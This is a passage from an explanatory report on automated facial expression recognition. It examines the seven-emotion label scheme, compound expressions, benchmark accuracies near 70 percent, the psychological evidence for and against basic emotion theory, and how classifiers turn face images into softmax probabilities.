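# Limits of Automated Facial Expression Recognition: Seven Emotions, Compound Expressions and Accuracy Below 70 Percent

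## What facial expression recognition does and where the 70 percent figure comes from

Facial expression recognition is the automatic analysis of a face in a photograph or video to determine its expression. In the most common form, a program takes a picture of a face and returns one of seven labels: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise or neutral. The six emotion labels come from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions, and some datasets add contempt as an eighth class. Developers have applied the technique to driver monitoring, teaching software, social robots, clinical assessment and market research. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 167 studies that used deep neural networks, 104 of which dealt mainly with sorting faces into named categories.

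### Identity, movement and feeling

In everyday speech, "face recognition" usually means identification, or matching a face to a name or a passport photograph. Expression recognition labels the laugh or scowl that an identification system should ignore, and it should give the same label to two strangers who are both laughing. Georgiou and colleagues left identification and verification out of their literature search, but many of the expression models in their survey start from networks first trained to tell people apart.

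A description of facial movement also differs from an expression label. It records what the visible parts of the face have done, for instance that the inner eyebrows have risen or the nose has wrinkled. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *RAF-AU Database*, call this sign-based coding and contrast it with judgement-based labelling, in which observers state what emotion they think a face shows. They collected both kinds of annotation for 4,601 faces from the internet. Expert coders recorded no movement in 253 of the images, either because there was none or because they could not be confident of it without a neutral picture of the same person. Ordinary observers had still seen emotion in those faces. Gaze, head position, gesture and the permanent shape of a face all affect what people perceive.

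A single movement can also contribute to several emotion labels. In the same data, parted lips were among the three movements that contributed most to the labels surprise, fear, happiness, sadness and anger.

Georgiou and colleagues reserve the term "facial affect recognition" for attempts to infer a hidden state such as felt emotion, pain or depression, usually with the help of voice, bodily signals or context. It differs from facial expression recognition in its target, not in the format of its output, since a score for pleasantness can describe either how a face looks or how the person feels. Many papers blur this distinction by using the term "facial emotion recognition" for the labelling of displayed expressions.

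People scowl in roughly 25 percent of the moments when they are angry, according to a review of more than 1,000 published findings summarised by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019). *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports the result in its title from a study of passengers in self-driving cars.

### One face, five descriptions

A photograph might show a woman with raised eyebrows, raised lip corners and parted lips. The Facial Action Coding System, a numbered catalogue of visible facial movements, lists these as action units 1 and 2 (the inner and outer brow), 12 (the lip corners) and 25 (the parted lips). In EmotioNet, a collection of about a million web images, a face with this combination has the label "happily surprised", according to *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017). The numbers given for her face below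 are invented for illustration.

A seven-class program computes a probability for each of its seven emotion labels and reports only the most probable one. If it gives a face 0.50 for happiness, 0.42 for surprise and a total of 0.08 for the other five, it reports "happiness" and leaves out surprise.

A longer list of emotions can include compound labels such as "happily surprised". Aleix Martinez photographed people posing such blends, and The Conversation printed the list of twelve two-part expressions, among them "sadly angry" and "fearfully disgusted". The muscle changes in the photographs looked like combinations of those in the component emotions. Mollahosseini and colleagues point out that such a list is still finite and that its labels don't show how strong an expression is. A slight, polite look of happy surprise and an astonished grin get the same label.

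**Valence and arousal.** Valence is a rating of how pleasant or unpleasant a face appears, and arousal is a rating of how activated or calm it appears. Both usually run from −1 to +1. The example face might get +0.6 on each. Mollahosseini and colleagues had their annotators choose an emotion word and also click on a point inside a circle whose axes were valence and arousal. Their software warned annotators who labeled a face happy but placed its arousal outside the range −0.2 to +0.5. An annotator who called this woman happy and rated her arousal at +0.6 would have seen the warning, which a confident annotator could override. The ratings can record small changes of intensity that a word cannot, but they do not specify which parts of the face moved, so rather different faces can get the same ratings.

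Some systems output **action units with intensities**, a list of facial movements each graded, typically from 0 to 5, such as brows at 2, lip corners at 3 and lips parted at 2. The list doesn't name an emotion, so anyone who wants one has to supply a rule for inferring emotions from movements.

A scanner, or a program that estimates depth, can represent the face as a 3D mesh of points. Comparing it with a neutral scan of the same person might show that the lip corners have moved 6 millimetres. Georgiou and colleagues treat this geometry mainly as an input that makes recognition less dependent on camera angle, and do not count it among the field's recognition tasks. Collections of 3D scans are small compared with collections of web photographs. BU-3DFE, a standard one, has 2,500 scans of 100 people.

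One program can produce several of these descriptions at once. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), an open-source toolkit for psychologists, takes a cropped colour image and returns a probability for each of the seven basic classes, the probability that each of 16 action units is present, and values for valence and arousal.

The descriptions also correlate. *OpenAHBU* (2026), another toolkit paper, cites a study in which people recalled events from their own lives. Their self-reported valence rose with the intensity of action unit 12 and fell with the intensity of action unit 4, the lowering of the brows. Such a correlation helps a program estimate one description from another, but not convert between them exactly.

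### What "categorical" and "quantitative" mean

Whether an output counts as a measurement depends on what arithmetic is valid for it. The usual classification, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946, has four levels.

On a *nominal* scale, the values are only names, so they show only whether two faces have the same label. Researchers often store the names as numbers, which can mislead. *DFEW* (Jiang, Zong and colleagues, 2020) codes happy as 1, sad as 2 and neutral as 3, so averaging the codes for a happy face and a neutral face gives 2, the code for sad.

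An *ordinal* scale adds order. A lip-corner pull of grade 4 is stronger than one of grade 2, but not necessarily twice as strong, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero point is a convention, as with degrees Celsius. Researchers treat valence and arousal as interval scales when they average ratings or subtract a prediction from a human score. This assumes that a person who moves a rating from 0.1 to 0.3 has perceived the same change as one who moves it from 0.7 to 0.9, which may not be true. And since zero valence marks a midpoint between unpleasant and pleasant, a face at +0.8 is not "twice as pleasant" as one at +0.4.

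A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so that multiplication makes sense. Six millimetres of lip movement is twice three millimetres.

| Output | The example face | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | happiness | nominal |
| Compound label | happily surprised | nominal |
| Action units with intensities | brows 2, lip corners 3, lips parted 2 | ordinal |
| Valence and arousal | +0.6 and +0.6 | treated as interval |
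| 3D shape | lip corners 6 mm from rest | ratio |

In this report, "categorical" means an output on a nominal scale, and "quantitative" means an output on an interval or ratio scale. Ordinal grades fall between the two because they give an order but don't measure the differences between grades. Compound labels are categorical because they only add names to the list, which may well be useful, and don't measure anything.

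The probability given with a label is easy to misread as the intensity of the expression. "Happiness, 50 percent" means that the program is 50 percent confident the face shows happiness, not that the face is half happy. A program can be 95 percent confident that a very faint smile shows happiness.

### The datasets

A recognition program learns from faces that people have labelled, and researchers score it on other labelled faces that they kept out of training. Six collections of labelled faces appear often in this research.

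- **FER-2013** holds 35,887 small greyscale images, 48 pixels square, which Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, gathered through web searches for emotion words and sorted into seven classes.
- **RAF-DB** holds 29,672 web photographs, each with labels from about 40 people, in seven basic and eleven compound classes. The usual seven-class test uses only the basic part, 15,339 images, of which *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) lists 3,068 as the test portion.
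- **AffectNet** holds about a million web images. Twelve annotators labelled some 450,000 of them by hand, with eight expression classes as well as valence and arousal.
- **Aff-Wild2** is a set of YouTube videos. It began with ratings of valence and arousal only, as *Aff-Wild2* (2018) describes, and later became the first database to combine them with action units and basic expressions, according to *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition* (2020). The edition in *United we stand, Divided we fall* (2025) has 594 videos and nearly three million frames.
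- **DFEW** consists of 16,372 film clips. Ten annotators judged each clip against seven classes, and the standard test keeps the 12,059 clips on which more than six of the ten agreed.
- **MAFW** consists of 10,045 clips from films, television and online video. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MAFW*, sorted them into 11 single and 32 multiple-expression categories, because they regarded seven or eight mutually exclusive labels as a poor match for the mixtures people show in real life.

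Researchers describe all six as "in the wild", meaning that nobody controlled the lighting, head pose or obstructions. The expressions are not necessarily spontaneous, because the people in the film clips are acting and many people in web photographs are posing.

### Where the figure applies

The claim examined here is that facial expression recognition still uses seven labels, handles compound expressions poorly, and is less than 70 percent accurate.

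The 70 percent figure is right for some tests and wrong for others. In the results that Georgiou and colleagues compiled, the best accuracy on AffectNet is a little over 68 percent, with either seven or eight classes. The best scores are in the fifties on MAFW and on FERV39k, a collection of some 39,000 video clips, though MAFW requires a choice among eleven classes. Accuracy is also below 70 percent on most tests of compound expressions. But several models exceed 92 percent on RAF-DB's seven basic classes, and scores above 90 are common on videos that volunteers recorded in laboratories. The best results on DFEW and FER-2013 are in the seventies.

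The model POSTER++ scored 92 percent on RAF-DB but 67 percent on AffectNet, so 70 percent is not a general ceiling for the technology. Both tests use web photographs and the same seven labels. One difference is that RAF-DB combines labels from about 40 people per image, while most AffectNet images have a label from only one person.

Earlier results help explain why the figure came to sound general. In the 2013 contest that introduced FER-2013, 56 teams submitted final entries and only the winner passed 70 percent. Goodfellow's own small experiment put human accuracy on those images at about 65 percent, plus or minus 5 points. Some years later, Damien Dupré and colleagues ran eight ready-made recognition programs on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions. The programs scored between 48 and 62 percent and human observers scored 72 percent, according to DCU Business School's *New Artificial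 Intelligence research from Dr Damien Dupré*. Nearly all the scores in the 2026 survey come instead from research models trained on one collection and tested on material from the same collection.

The claim about seven labels fairly describes the standard test and much current software, but it is too strong as a description of research. By the survey's count, the share of studies addressing something other than basic categories has grown modestly, from 34 percent of those published up to 2022 to 41 percent of those published since.

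The evidence on compound expressions generally supports the claim of accuracy below 70 percent, but there is little of it. Few dispute that these expressions are hard to recognize, and *Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions* (2026) attributes the difficulty to their being subtle, ambiguous and similar to the basic ones. The survey's comparison of methods built for compound expressions has only four results from three methods. Three of the results fall between 55 and 60 percent, and the fourth, from posed photographs, is about 74 percent. The four also use different class lists and scoring rules, so "below 70" is a reasonable summary of the results on everyday images but not yet a well-measured limit.

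## What the seven-emotion framework assumes about faces

The label lists in current datasets go back to an argument about culture. In the 1960s the dominant view was that society alone determines how people use their faces. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins disagreed and helped two younger researchers, Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard, design similar experiments without telling either about the other. Ekman (1993) called this "an unwelcome surprise", but it gave the field two independent sets of results. Both men showed photographs of faces to people in Western and Eastern countries and found high agreement about which emotion each face expressed. Ekman and Wallace Friesen then took photographs to the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands who had seen few films or magazines from which they might have learned Western expressions.

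These studies became the main early evidence for basic emotion theory. Its several versions share the idea that a small set of distinct emotions evolved because each helped people deal with a common kind of threat (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, 2025). Each emotion is supposed to have its own universal signal, bodily response and function. Theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Ekman's original list included surprise as a sixth.

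### Two lists of seven

Contempt was added later, having been treated as a minor variant of disgust. Ekman and Friesen expected its expression to differ between cultures. To test this, they showed three candidate expressions to 554 college students in ten countries, who chose one word from a list of seven (*A New Pan-Cultural Facial Expression of Emotion*, 1986). Of the students, 75 percent chose contempt for a face with one lip corner tightened and slightly raised, 36 percent for the same movement on both sides of the mouth, and 19 percent for a raised upper lip. That brought Ekman's list to seven emotions. He later proposed a longer list, but the Paul Ekman Group still advertises pictures of the "seven universal emotions", including contempt, in *New Guinea Facial Expression Photos*.

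Most datasets use a different seven, the original six plus neutral. Neutral isn't an emotion in Ekman's theory, but datasets include it because many faces in ordinary photographs have no clear expression and a classifier still has to label them. The Extended Cohn-Kanade dataset, a widely used laboratory collection, has contempt among its seven emotion labels, while AffectNet's eight classes include both contempt and neutral. Two papers that report results on "seven expressions" may therefore have tested different things. A face with one raised lip corner counts as contempt on Ekman's list, but the usual dataset list has no label for contempt, so the program will probably call the face happy or neutral.

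### The assumptions

Sorting faces with either list involves five assumptions:

- Expressions fall into discrete kinds, with few faces in between.
- Each kind has a typical configuration, a set of facial movements that marks it off from the others.
- People everywhere recognize that configuration and give it the same emotional meaning, so an annotator in one country can label a face from another.
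- One face carries one kind of expression at a time.
- The list covers what matters, so that putting every other expression under the nearest name, or under neutral, loses little.

Ekman did not hold all of these assumptions. He and Friesen described faces that blend two emotions, and his longer list included about fifteen emotions, among them amusement, embarrassment, guilt and relief. Stratton and Hand, in *Bridging the Gap Between Automated and Human Facial Emotion Perception*, describe his successive lists and note that computer vision has relied mostly on the first. The assumption that exactly one of seven labels fits any face comes from the format of the tests.

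Macmillan's *Six basic human emotional expressions* describes the typical configuration for surprise, based on a model whom Ekman and Friesen told which muscles to move. The brows go up and wrinkle the forehead horizontally, the eyes open until white shows above the iris, and the jaw drops with no tension around the mouth. In anger, the brows come down and draw together, the eyelids tighten, and the lips press together or open into a tense square. The brows alone would distinguish surprise from anger. Fear is much closer to surprise, since both have raised brows and wide eyes, and the two were hard to tell apart from the beginning.

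### What the early studies found

In a 1969 study, Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Friesen asked people in five societies to match photographs to six emotion terms, one of which combined disgust and contempt. The Fore answered in either Pidgin or their own language. The table shows the percentage of people in four of the societies who chose the expected term, based on the results reproduced in Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*.

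| Face shown | United States | Japan | Fore (Pidgin) | Fore (own language) | Sadong, Borneo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust-contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | no majority (sadness 26, happiness 23) |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | mostly anger (56) | 52 |

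Guessing among six terms would produce about 17 percent agreement, and nearly every figure is well above that. Agreement on happiness is high in every group. Agreement on fear, disgust and surprise is roughly half as high in the New Guinea and Borneo groups as in the American group, and most of the Fore who answered in their own language called the sad faces angry. Whether these results support universality depends a good deal on whether one compares them with 17 percent or with 90 percent.

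Ekman and Friesen changed the task for their 1971 study. A Fore participant heard a short story and picked the matching face from three photographs. Adults picked the happy face 86 to 100 percent of the time, depending on which other faces were shown, and the angry face 82 to 87 percent of the time. Children, who chose from only two photographs, did even better. But the stories helped a lot. The one for happiness was "His (her) friends have come and he (she) is happy", and those for sadness, anger and fear also named the emotion.

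The ten-country study of 1986 produced the most uniform figures. Besides the contempt faces, the students judged three photographs for each of the six older emotions, and a majority chose the expected word in 178 of the 180 combinations of photograph and country. Average agreement was about 90 percent for happiness and surprise, 86 for sadness, 80 for fear, and 74 for disgust and anger. But as Ekman and Friesen pointed out, all the participants were college students with access to some of the same films and television.

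The photographs also limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The models in the 1986 study followed instructions about which muscles to contract, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the researchers assigned to those muscles. High agreement means many people read such faces the same way, but we can't infer from it how often anyone makes these faces in daily life or what the person feels at the time.

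### How a fixed list of answers raises agreement

In a forced-choice test, participants must pick from answers that the researcher supplies. The simplest effect is that correct guesses raise the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people in 100 would recognize a fearful face unaided and the other 60 guess at random. If they choose from seven words, about 9 of the guessers will pick fear, and the score rises to 49 percent. If they choose from three photographs, about 20 will guess correctly, and the score rises to 60 percent.

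A list also merges answers that would otherwise differ. People who would have said "annoyed", "stern" or "concentrating" may all tick "anger" because no other option is closer. People can also answer by elimination. In a Penn State class exercise, students match seven faces to seven names, and many report identifying contempt last.

The alternatives offered in a test can affect the answer more than the face does. In the 1971 study, 87 percent of Fore adults picked the fearful face for the fear story when the other two photographs showed sadness and disgust. When the alternatives were sadness and surprise, only 28 percent did, which is below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Penn State reports that 67 percent chose the surprised face. The high score therefore shows that the Fore could tell fear from sadness and disgust, but not that they had a separate category for fear.

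This doesn't explain the whole result. Guessing can't produce 90 percent agreement from a list of seven, and according to Ekman, Izard found that people in literate societies still agreed across cultures on most emotions when they chose their own words. But in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) counted only six published experiments that compared Westerners with people from a small, remote society. Four of the six supplied emotion words or stories, and only experiments of that kind gave strong evidence of universal recognition.

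*Recognizing Spontaneous Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Crivelli et al., 2017) later tested both formats with young Trobriand Islanders. The participants saw five photographs of spontaneous expressions among the Fore, which Ekman had taken and published with a basic emotion for each. Depending on the photograph, between 0 and 16 percent agreed with Ekman's label when they used their own words, and between 13 and 38 percent of a second group did when they chose from a short list. The list raised agreement, but not by much, and the faces were unposed, like those a recognition program is supposed to handle.

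### Sorting faces without words

Gendron and colleagues wanted to know what people do with the standard faces when nobody mentions emotion words. After exclusions, their samples were 54 Himba, who are semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors to a science museum in Boston. They used 36 photographs, in which six African American models each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face.

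Half of each group sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone pictured in a pile felt the same emotion. The other half did the same after hearing the six terms in their own language, and the researchers repeated the terms during the task. A cluster analysis then grouped the photographs by how often people had put them in the same pile.

If people could tell the six expressions apart by sight alone, they should have sorted the faces into six clusters in every condition. Americans who sorted freely formed separate clusters for smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but put sad and disgusted faces together. Americans who heard emotion words separated all six. Himba who sorted freely formed separate clusters for smiling and wide-eyed faces, but not for scowls, pouts or wrinkled noses. Hearing the words did not produce six clusters among the Himba.

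Americans mostly described their piles with emotion names such as "sadness", using an average of 4.45 per person, compared with 0.81 for the Himba. The Himba more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something.

Gendron and colleagues computed a consistency score, the share of faces in a pile that belonged to its most common category. The score was 67 percent for the Americans and 50 percent for the Himba, and it is not comparable with forced-choice accuracy. The words raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent across the two cultures, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that sorting differs between the cultures is therefore stronger than the evidence that words cause the difference. Van Heijst and colleagues cite a later experiment that also counts against a large role for words. American adults learned three unfamiliar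 emotion categories and did no better when the feedback included a name for each.

Even the two clusters that both cultures shared may not show that people recognized happiness and fear. The smiling faces were the only pleasant ones in the set, and the fearful faces were the most agitated, so people could have separated them by pleasantness and arousal alone. Gendron and colleagues call this speculation, since the photographs included no surprised faces and no second pleasant expression, which could have settled the question.

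*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* replicates the general finding with two studies in northern Tanzania, which found little evidence of universal emotion perception. The Hadza matter to this debate because they still hunt and gather much of their food, and evolutionary accounts of expression usually appeal to how our hunter-gatherer ancestors lived.

These results fit the theory of constructed emotion, a rival to Ekman's account developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of Gendron's co-authors. In this theory, emotion categories are concepts that the brain builds from past experience and applies to the state of the body and the situation, so no category has a fixed facial expression. Van Heijst and colleagues conclude that ample evidence supports both theories and that they partly explain different things, one emotion and the other conscious feeling. Annotators who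 label a dataset by choosing from seven words are doing the task in which agreement is highest, and their agreement partly reflects concepts they share.

### Different templates behind the same words

Rachael Jack and colleagues (2012) examined the assumption of typical configurations by studying what observers expect to see. Because posed photographs can only show whether people accept a configuration the researcher already has in mind, the team animated faces with random combinations of muscle movements. They asked 15 European and 15 Chinese participants which of the six basic emotions, if any, each animation showed. By tracking which movements went with which answers, the team could reconstruct what each participant expected an angry or a frightened face to look like.

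According to the summary in *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the Europeans' expectations fell into six distinct sets of movements, while the Chinese participants' sets were less consistent and overlapped across the six emotions. The mouth and lower face carried more of the information for Europeans, and the eyes and upper face carried more for Chinese participants. A European and a Chinese annotator could therefore use the word "fear", properly translated, for somewhat different faces, and could label the same face differently without either being careless.

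Critics accepted the data more readily than the conclusion. In an earlier experiment by Jack's group, East Asian observers had tended to confuse fear and disgust with other expressions. But *Emotions are Still Universal*, a commentary in Discover, pointed out that a score of 58 percent is far above the 14 percent expected from guessing among seven options. The task would have failed altogether if the two cultures did not share some understanding of the terms. *Cultural similarities and differences in facial identity and expression processing* (Yan, 2016) found that Chinese and Western observers judged expressions in quite similar ways. Disa Sauter and Frank Eisner objected that commonalities outweigh differences, and Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2013) argued the opposite in *Reply to Sauter and Eisner*.

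Much of this is a disagreement about emphasis, and 15 people per culture is a small sample for supporting either view. Jack's later work suggests how both could be right. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* describes a project in which her group modelled the expressions that Western European and East Asian participants associated with more than 60 emotion words. The group found four broad patterns of movement common to both cultures, rather than six, as well as differences between the cultures. If that is correct, facial expressions have a shared structure, but with fewer categories than Ekman's list.

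### Longer lists and real-life contexts

Ekman, who defends basic emotion theory, holds that expressions are both universal and culture-specific (Paul Ekman Group, *Universal Facial Expressions*). People learn "display rules" about when to show, hide or exaggerate an expression, so the same expression can appear on different occasions in different societies. Ekman (1999) also wrote in *Facial expressions* that most of the attacks are on one kind of evidence, the judgement of photographs, although researchers have studied universality in other ways.

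*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles on the faces people make and concluded that the production of emotional expressions is largely universal, with cultural nuances that depend on whether the expressions are posed or spontaneous. Several of the studies compared infants, and others compared Olympic athletes who had just won or lost.

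The review also includes the study that did most to lengthen the list of emotions, by Daniel Cordaro and colleagues (2018). They had 108 students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States act out 22 emotions, and coded more than 2,600 displays of the face and body. Each emotion had a core pattern that appeared in all five cultures, along with local variations, and some were more universal than others. Recent versions of the theory therefore allow for about twenty expressions, including embarrassment, pride, interest and awe. They still assume that expressions have typical configurations, but they allow variants and no longer treat six or seven emotions as enough.

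People asked to pose an emotion may still produce a stereotype. The largest attempt to avoid this problem is Cowen and Keltner's *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020, in *Nature*'s January 2021 volume), which used 6 million publicly available videos from 144 countries. One neural network scored the faces for 16 expressions, including amusement, awe, concentration, doubt, pain and triumph. Other software identified the context, such as a wedding, a fireworks display or a sports match, from the video's content in one experiment and from the accompanying text in another. The researchers then calculated which expressions were more common than usual in which contexts, and compared the results across 12 world regions.

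Each expression had its own profile of contexts, and the profiles were about 70 percent preserved across regions. For example, awe was associated with fireworks and triumph with competitive sport. This is good evidence against the view that facial movements are arbitrary local conventions. The forced-choice objection doesn't apply in its usual form, because the evidence comes from a large number of videos and not from participants choosing words in an experiment.

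The study is weak evidence for a list of seven, however. The network distinguished 16 expressions, most of which are not in the standard label set, and fear and disgust were not among them. The team chose the 16 in advance, so the study could not determine how many kinds of expression there are or whether they have sharp boundaries. The associations are also statistical, so an expression can be more frequent at weddings than elsewhere in every region of the world even if most faces at most weddings show something else.

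The network's training also limits what the study can show. The network learned the 16 expressions from clips that English speakers in India had labelled in English, then applied those categories to faces from everywhere. "Awe" in a Brazilian or Japanese video therefore means a facial pattern that those raters would call awe. The study can still support the finding that this pattern recurs in similar situations, because the network applied the same criteria in every region. It does not show that Brazilians or Japanese would see awe in the pattern, since nobody asked them. The network also could not identify expressions for which the English list had no word.

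Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, partly closed this gap. Their 5,833 participants in six countries looked at photographs of natural expressions, imitated them on camera, and rated what each meant on 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. A neural network then learned to predict each country's ratings from the imitations, so the original person's appearance and the photograph's background could not influence the result. The researchers found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, 21 of them with strong evidence of universality. The research came largely from Hume AI, a company that sells expression-analysis software. The researchers also still chose the terms themselves, though their list was far longer.

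Both studies follow what Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner call semantic space theory, which treats expressions as points in a multidimensional space. Researchers use data to determine how many dimensions people reliably distinguish, whether the points form separate clusters or blend gradually, and whether emotion names or broad scales such as valence describe them better. In an earlier study of reactions to videos, Cowen and Keltner found 27 categories with fuzzy boundaries between them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) applies the same approach to 45,231 filmed reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and reports at least 12 dimensions of experience that a neural network could predict from the face.

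The counts of 12, 16, 22, 27 and 28 differ partly because the studies measured different things and offered different terms. All are well above seven, and the fuzzy boundaries are as much of a problem for the seven standard labels as the higher counts. In a survey that Stratton and Hand cite, 80 percent of 149 emotion researchers believed in universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. One can hold that view and still reject the assumption that each face carries a single expression. Ekman's group let observers in ten cultures rate how strongly a photograph showed each of seven emotions. The expected emotion got the highest rating, but the others could also score above zero.

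## How a face image becomes one of seven labels, and why the field kept the labels

In its last step, a standard recognition program turns its scores for the seven emotions into shares of a fixed total, which builds in the assumption that a face shows only one expression.

### From a photograph to seven scores

The program first finds the face. Older systems used hand-designed detectors. Most current ones use a neural network such as MTCNN, which returns a box around the face and the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until these points are close to standard positions, because a tilted head can change more pixels than a frown. The program crops the face and resizes it, often to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, with three colour values per pixel, the result is a list of 150,528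 numbers.

During training, the software also randomly flips, crops and brightens the pictures, and sometimes blanks out a patch, so that the network doesn't depend on accidental details. A mistake at any of these stages affects every later stage. Georgiou and colleagues note that few studies measure how much each stage contributes, and that adjusting the lighting or varying the images can erase the fine skin texture that slight facial movements produce. With video, a typical program samples 16 frames from a clip and assigns one label to the whole clip, even if only a few frames show the expression.

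Next, a pre-trained network reduces the image to a much shorter list of numbers, called features. ResNet-18, a small network often used in this research, produces 512 of them. The network learns these features during training, without anyone specifying what each one represents. It usually learns to recognize people or everyday objects first, and then to label expressions.

The last layer computes one score for each emotion as a weighted sum of the features:

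zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the list of features, wₖ is the list of weights for emotion k, and bₖ is a constant. For seven emotions and 512 features, the layer has 3,591 adjustable numbers, out of about 11 million in the network. A developer could replace this layer with one that outputs valence and arousal and keep the rest of the design. So the seven labels come from the choice of last layer and training data.

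### Softmax and cross-entropy

The scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₇)]

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. The second column shows invented scores that the network might give a smiling woman with slightly raised eyebrows.

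| Emotion | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.60 |
| Surprise | 2.1 | 8.17 | 0.25 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| Fear | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Sadness | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Disgust | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Anger | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The exponentials add up to about 33.3, and 20.09 divided by 33.3 is 0.60. The program reports "happiness".

The 0.60 for happiness depends on the other six scores as well as her smile, so it doesn't measure how strong the smile is. If she raises her eyebrows further and keeps the same smile, so that the surprise score rises from 2.1 to 3.0 and the other scores stay the same, the probability of happiness drops from 0.60 to 0.44, level with surprise. The probability also depends on which emotions the developers put on the list. If they had left out surprise, the original face would have got 0.80 for happiness.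 Adding 10 to all seven scores would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

What the 0.60 does mean depends on how the network was trained. For each training image, the software compares the probabilities with the annotator's label and computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(y₁ ln p₁ + y₂ ln p₂ + … + y₇ ln p₇)

In the usual set-up, y is 1 for the annotator's label and 0 for the other six, so the loss is −ln p for that label. If the annotator labelled this woman happy, the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the label was surprise, the loss is 1.41, and if it was anger, 4.51. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this many times over the whole collection.

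Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators would call faces like hers happy and 40 would call them surprised. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.60 and 0.40, so under ideal conditions the output estimates how likely an annotator is to choose each word. Real networks may be overconfident, because when an image has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 1. Using the output as a probability therefore requires checking that faces given 0.60 for happiness have that label about 60 percent of the time.

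The competition between classes also affects what the network learns. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is pₖ − yₖ. When the label is happiness, the slope is −0.40 for happiness and +0.25 for surprise, so the training step raises the happiness score and lowers the surprise score, even if the woman looks both happy and surprised. Separate yes-or-no outputs for each emotion would avoid this, and some systems for compound expressions use them.

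### Network designs

Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image. The first filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones combine these into larger patterns such as a wrinkle beside the eye. These networks need relatively little computation, but they need many layers to connect distant parts of the face. Georgiou and colleagues found this design in 73 percent of the studies published up to 2022, and in roughly a third of those published since.

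A transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, so an image 224 pixels square becomes 196 patches. In each layer, a step called attention updates each patch's description with a weighted mixture of all the others, so the network can relate the brows to the mouth from the first layer. Transformers usually need more pre-training data than convolutional networks. Many recent models are hybrids, in which a convolutional network extracts local features and a transformer combines them. None of these families consistently performs best on still photographs, but transformers have most of the top results on video.

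A landmark-assisted model also receives the positions of points on the face. POSTER, a hybrid model from 2023, processes the image and the landmarks in separate streams and uses attention to combine them. Removing the landmark stream, with the rest of the set-up unchanged, lowered accuracy from 67.31 to 64.95 percent on the seven-class AffectNet test, and from 92.05 to 90.51 percent on RAF-DB, or about 47 of the 3,068 test images. The landmarks therefore add a little information that the network had not already extracted from the pixels. In both cases, the model was trained and tested on the same collection, and nobody has isolated the effect of landmarks on a new one.

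Pre-training can make a larger difference. In masked-autoencoder pre-training, a network learns to fill in randomly hidden patches of an image or video. This needs no emotion labels, so developers can use very large collections. Developers pre-trained the video model MAE-DFER once on Kinetics-400, a set of human action clips, and once on VoxCeleb2, a set of videos of people talking. After training on DFEW's labels, the Kinetics-400 version scored 70.61 percent and the VoxCeleb2 version 74.60 percent. S2D, another video model, gained about five points on DFEW when it started from a network pre-trained on AffectNet's faces instead of general photographs. A network seems to do considerably better when it has already learned how faces vary.

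Training on facial movements can help as well. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) describes a network that learned expression labels from film and web clips and action units from BP4D, a laboratory collection. Its overall accuracy was 0.94 points higher on DFEW, 1.57 on FERV39k and 1.11 on MAFW than that of a version that learned only the expression labels. On DFEW, the gain was 2.98 points when every emotion counted equally, which suggests that the rarer emotions benefited most.

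Some of the progress on video comes from using sound as well as the face. MMA-DFER, which has one of the highest scores on DFEW, also analyzes the soundtrack. It scored 77.92 percent on one part of the test, while its visual network alone scored 67.15 percent. This gap somewhat overstates the value of sound, because the developers adapted the full model to the task more thoroughly than the visual network. Still, a score in the high seventies on DFEW may partly reflect tone of voice.

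### Recognizing expressions from a text prompt

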